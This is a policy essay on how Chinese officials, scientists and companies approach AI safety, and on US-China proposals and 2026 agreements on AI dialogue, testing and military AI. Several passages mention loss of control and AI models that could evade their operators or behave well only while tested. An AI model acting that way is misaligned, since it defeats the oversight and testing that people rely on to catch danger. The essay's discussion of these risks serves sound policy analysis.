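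In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. This is very close to what Xue's committee wrote in 2021. Xi may have got the idea from other people, but he now uses language that once came mainly from experts. The speech is weaker evidence that China has acted, since Xi was still calling for much the same systems fifteen months after the Politburo session.

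Singer and colleagues think the government's support for CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". The association's design fits this view, since it talks to foreigners but does no testing, which lets China take part in international discussions without burdening its AI companies. In their July paper, Singer and Sheehan also wrote that progress on safety had been slow and "largely limited to its scientific expert community". Their example was the official talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent some of their best technical specialists to discuss safety, but the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign policy officials with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

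On this evidence, the scientists have helped put catastrophic risk on the official agenda but have not yet won requirements that would slow or stop the release of a dangerous model.

### What the companies promised

The safety commitments signed by companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are another possible sign of influence. Singer and Sheehan count sixteen signatories in their July paper, but the number is almost certainly seventeen, as Singer and colleagues, Concordia AI and China Media Project all report. Concordia AI dates the signing to 24 December 2024.

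They promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, improve data security, allow more outside oversight and support research on frontier safety. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) presents these pledges as a convergence with Western companies. The pledges resemble the commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The main difference is that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining levels of risk that would require a company to act. Without such levels, a company can find a serious danger in testing and still release the model without breaking its promise.

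The commitments are voluntary, though CAICT asked the companies to report by March 2025 on how they were carrying them out. In July 2025, CnAISDA reissued them with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu in 2024 and 01.AI and MiniMax in early 2025. Singer and colleagues write that none of the three had fulfilled them by October 2025, and that compliance was patchy worldwide.

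China Media Project doubts that the signatories mean the same thing by safety as their Western counterparts do. Ten of the seventeen contributed to technical standards for testing whether a model recognises, for example, that advocating human rights can threaten state power. The pledges may still be sincere, because a company can screen for both political content and weapons advice. But much of the promised "safety testing" could be political screening, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the tests.

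### Do Chinese elites expect AGI?

People have less reason to fear losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts across most fields, if they doubt that it is near. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Daniel Fu (2025) found many such doubters among Chinese officials, academics and business leaders. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said that large language models were overhyped and far from being real tools of production. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people were generalising from isolated successes.

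Fu calls this scepticism the prevailing consensus, but the evidence for that is weak. His survey data are from March 2023, before China's first AI chatbot. Several of his examples are also not about AGI. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, objected to companies wasting resources by repeatedly building the same kind of model. Zhu Songchun, who called the field "chaotic" in substance, directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI and thinks enthusiasm for large models has pushed aside more basic research.

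Government priorities are better evidence of how the leadership thinks. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts China's focus on useful applications with the American pursuit of speculative breakthroughs. Sheehan makes a similar point in an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). He says Americans in the field interpret every new result as evidence about how close AGI is, while China's leaders don't start by assuming it is coming. Xi sees AI as a technology that can improve a huge number of industries.

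Others think this view underestimates Chinese ambitions. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argued that the party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. It relied partly on a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, which is better evidence of Alibaba's views than of the party's. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he told Thompson that his view was unusual. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) wrote in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

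Scepticism about AGI therefore now explains the companies' behaviour less well than the leadership's. But companies that expect AGI won't necessarily worry about it. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can use the safety methods American companies develop. If so, they could believe in AGI and still spend little on controlling it. Some dangers, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, don't require AGI.

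### Rejection or scepticism?

In 2026, American AI companies gave Chinese officials and experts a specific proposal to respond to. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he called for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models.

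The official response was hostile. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering" that "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance". The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script".

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that the officials and state newspapers mostly attacked the way Amodei talked about China and his plan to hold it back, and did not reject pacing outright. Sheehan and Zhuang also found scepticism in the wider technology and policy community, where some people doubted the motives of those calling for a slowdown and others doubted that it could work. Unlike people who would reject pacing on any terms, these sceptics might change their minds if the terms were fairer or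 if each side could check that the other was complying.

State media partly support this reading. In the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. If the experts distrust supporters and opponents of a slowdown equally, they are objecting to American intentions and not to a slowdown itself.

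Sheehan and Zhuang also report private conversations in which "some influential members" of the AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing. Such conversations are useful because Chinese advisers have little to gain from contradicting the foreign ministry in public, but they are hard for anyone else to check. Experts who talk to an American think tank are probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues, and some may want to seem flexible to keep the contact going. The conversations are reasonable evidence that some people in China are interested in pacing, but not of how many are or whether the leadership agrees with them. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that neither government agreed to slow down when Trump and Xi met in September.

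After mid-November, just before Sheehan and Zhuang's article appeared, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, so greater fear of catastrophe does not necessarily lead to support for pacing.

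On 2 December, senior Chinese advisers publicly opposed a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum co-hosted by Tsinghua. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI strategy, as saying that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". His position is much closer to rejection than to scepticism. A proposal for pacing without export controls would address many of the complaints in the *Global Times*, but not Gao's objection to restricting AI.

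## What do the authors recommend for the United States and China?

Singer and Sheehan offered governments little advice in 2025. Although the October article has "What to do About Them" in its title, they spend nearly all of it on what Chinese experts fear and how Framework 2.0 might turn into rules. In the June paper on CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues go a little further, advising less focus on the formal structure of cooperation and more on creating conditions in which each country adopts good safety ideas for its own reasons.

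China founded CnAISDA, for example, without a treaty obliging it to. Chinese scientists wanted a counterpart to the foreign institutes and argued for one at home. An idea with domestic supporters is more likely to survive worsening relations with Washington. But a government that adopts a safety idea for its own reasons may adopt only the parts that suit it, and China's leaders backed an association that talks to foreigners but does no testing.

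### Talks about testing

In May 2026, the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Singer (2026) made a more specific proposal in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. He called for narrow official talks on the most extreme AI risks, beginning with how to test models for them. Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 and other frontier models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. People could misuse either country's models to cause harm anywhere, so neither government could contain the danger alone.

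Singer compares such tests to the crash tests cars undergo before sale. AI is harder to test because developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them. The tests are also immature in both countries and mostly lack common standards. Officials could compare methods, such as how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so its developer can fix the weakness.

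He also thinks neither side should tell the other how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields like biology that could increase the danger.

Singer and the researcher Christina Knight had already suggested an agenda in which the two sides first agree on what the risks are, and then compare the methods that work best for making models safer. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* endorses both topics and adds a short list of risks to start with, including cyberattacks, CBRN misuse, and ordinary unreliability, such as defective code that could cripple critical infrastructure. Unreliability may be the easiest of these to discuss, because methods for catching a model's mistakes reveal little about weapons.

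*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), an April 2025 study that Singer co-wrote, considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side opportunities to do harm. It concludes that two areas may be suitable for cooperation. One is research on verification mechanisms, which would let one party check what another is doing with AI. The other is shared protocols, or common procedures for safety work. Singer's talks about how to run a red team fit the second area well. Sharing the tests themselves would be riskier, since a detailed test for knowledge of biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge.

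### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) sets out a broader approach that Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and that Washington and Beijing will make the most important decisions separately. Each country would keep developing AI while reducing the risks, because its own security requires both, whatever the other country does.

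Talks could still make AI safer in both countries, which matters to each because an AI catastrophe could cross borders. Each government could also learn from them what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume it has none and is racing ahead, and may then feel they have to cut corners too.

Sheehan thinks the United States and China could learn from each other. Frontier safety research is better established in the United States, which could share ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator. China has more experience with regulatory tools such as registering models and writing technical standards. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how Chinese regulators put their rules into practice, though he does not want it to copy the rules themselves, many of which conflict with free speech. He also expects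 that some safety breakthroughs may come from China.

### When is a safety technique worth sharing?

Work on safety can also make a rival's AI more powerful. Sheehan accepts this when the gain in safety is much larger than the gain in capability. For example, he thinks a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is probably something "we would want even our adversaries to adopt".

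The percentages are only illustrative, but simple arithmetic shows the assumptions behind them. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the disaster would do 100 units of damage. The expected damage is 4 units. If "25% safer" means that the chance falls by a quarter, to 3%, and the added capability raises the damage to 102 units, the expected damage falls to about 3.1. The technique stops being worthwhile only if the added capability makes the disaster about a third worse, at 133 units, because 3% of 133 is again about 4.

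A small gain in capability could sometimes do that. A model that gets 49 of the 50 steps in a weapons recipe right may be useless to a novice until it gets the last step right. The benefit could also disappear if companies use the safer model more widely because they trust it more. If they use it a third more, and the danger grows with use, the chance of a disaster is back to 4%.

The tradeoff looks worse for open-weight models, because a user can remove some of the safeguards and keep the added capability. Weighing safeguards against capability also leaves out the rivalry between the United States and China. An American official might object to a technique that lowers the risk of accidents if it also helps the Chinese military.

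A developer can test the same model with and without the technique and compare, for example, how often it helps with dangerous requests and how well it writes code. These tests cover only part of safety and capability, and nobody can measure either on a single scale. An American company could run the tests on its own model, but the results might not hold for a Chinese model. Government testers could repeat the tests if companies gave them access. Loss of control is harder to measure than misuse, because a model capable of evading its operators might behave well during a test.

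Sheehan's rule is therefore most useful for misuse safeguards whose effects show up clearly in tests. If technical exchanges seem too risky, he suggests discussing only broad approaches to testing.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and set up some of the channels that Singer and Sheehan wanted. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the following week, according to The Standard. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would use the talks to seek best practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. This goal is close to Singer's concern with misuse, but it is awkward for China because it has many open-weight models.

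eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported that the two countries' economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. After the visit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the same two measures but kept the term "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

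The definition of an incident matters. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security at the preparatory talks. A government may be least willing to report those incidents, because a report could reveal a weakness or a secret project.

Shortly before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. Singer had proposed almost exactly this in May. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also mentions that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

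The main result Bessent reported from Shenzhen was about military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much weaker because it would let armies automate smaller attacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes both quotations.

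China's account was more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), nine days after the meeting.

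| Meeting in 2026 | What it produced on AI | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start an official dialogue | Agenda and participants |
| Washington, September | A named dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | An understanding on military AI, according to Bessent | Its exact terms, and whether China describes it the same way |

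The next round of the dialogue was due in November, but neither Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen nor Xinhua's report mentions it. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Objections to the talks

The most obvious reason for doubt is that the two countries' first official AI dialogue, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, stalled after China sent foreign policy officials to meet American technical experts. Singer adds that those officials wanted export controls lifted. But six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

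Singer replies that China now takes extreme risks more seriously. He cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his own company's. This is good evidence that some Chinese researchers could hold the conversation Singer wants, but Beijing may not send them. The economic officials who prepared the September agreement were also an odd choice for a discussion of red teams. If they run the dialogue without specialists, the Americans could repeat the mistake China made in Geneva.

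Another worry is that China will again use the talks to ask for chips. Singer rejects any deal in which the United States loosens export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan agrees. He thinks safety takes sustained effort, and that a government that treats it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain.

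This argument is convincing for research and testing, which are easy to do half-heartedly. It is weaker for a single step that outsiders can check, such as letting inspectors into a data centre, because China could do that properly even if it cared only about the chips. The bargain would still be risky for the United States, which could not take the chips back if China later shut the inspectors out.

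Keeping chips out of the AI talks will be difficult because both governments keep changing their trade controls. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China had suspended export controls on rare earths until November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Such frequent changes give Chinese officials good reason to keep asking about the rules. After Shenzhen, Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, still counted chips and export controls among the big disputes.

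Talks could also leak knowledge that helps someone build a weapon or a more powerful model. Singer's limits on sharing would reduce this danger, but only if the officials present can recognise what is sensitive. He therefore wants the US government to work closely with AI companies, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. Those interests could be a problem because an American company may gain from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors and may prefer safety standards that it already meets.

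Besides company experts, the talks need more people and institutions to carry on the work between meetings. CnAISDA, an obvious Chinese partner, still had no dedicated staff in October 2025. Track II dialogues can do some of the preparation. At a round in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and worked through specific scenarios, according to Tsinghua CISS. They also compared what each side means by "loss of control", which is useful because Chinese writers have not settled on a definition. But unofficial experts cannot commit their governments, so officials in each government have to take up their work.

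Even in a well-staffed dialogue, neither side could check most of what the other says. Sheehan argues that a long technical conversation still often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on safeguards. Combining that evidence with an analysis of China's interests would help Americans predict what China might do without having to trust its promises.

That is a sensible use of talks, but a government can understand a risk without deciding to avoid it. A delegation of China's best safety scientists could impress the Americans and still have little say over what Chinese companies release. The American delegation could give a similarly misleading impression if its experts cared more about safety than the president did.

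Verification would give firmer evidence, but suspicion will make it hard to set up. American rules from January 2026 require H200 chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, and an analysis from Fudan University describes Chinese fears that someone could tamper with them on the way or install back doors. A device that monitored how Chinese companies use their chips would probably raise the same fears. Joint research on verification, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, might help, because Chinese engineers would be more likely to accept a device they had helped design and could inspect.

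The hardest objection to Sheehan's approach is that parallel action may be far too little if the danger is close. Jeffrey Prescott, in another Carnegie commentary, wrote that the state visit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient" and says that the two countries would then need to adapt quickly. He defends it as a realistic start and warns that unrealistic goals could make the talks fail.

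Singer and Sheehan don't say what evidence should cause the governments to change course, or how they could do it quickly. A binding limit on frontier AI would need agreed definitions and a way to catch cheating, which could take years to develop. If the two countries wait for a frightening incident before they begin, they may be unable to reach an agreement that anyone can verify.

American policy makes this problem worse. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue in September but said it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". That position is compatible with safety in parallel, which needs no binding agreement. But it would be an obstacle if Sheehan's approach proved insufficient and the two countries needed common rules. Preparing for that case would mean starting work on verification now, while neither government has to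 commit to using it.
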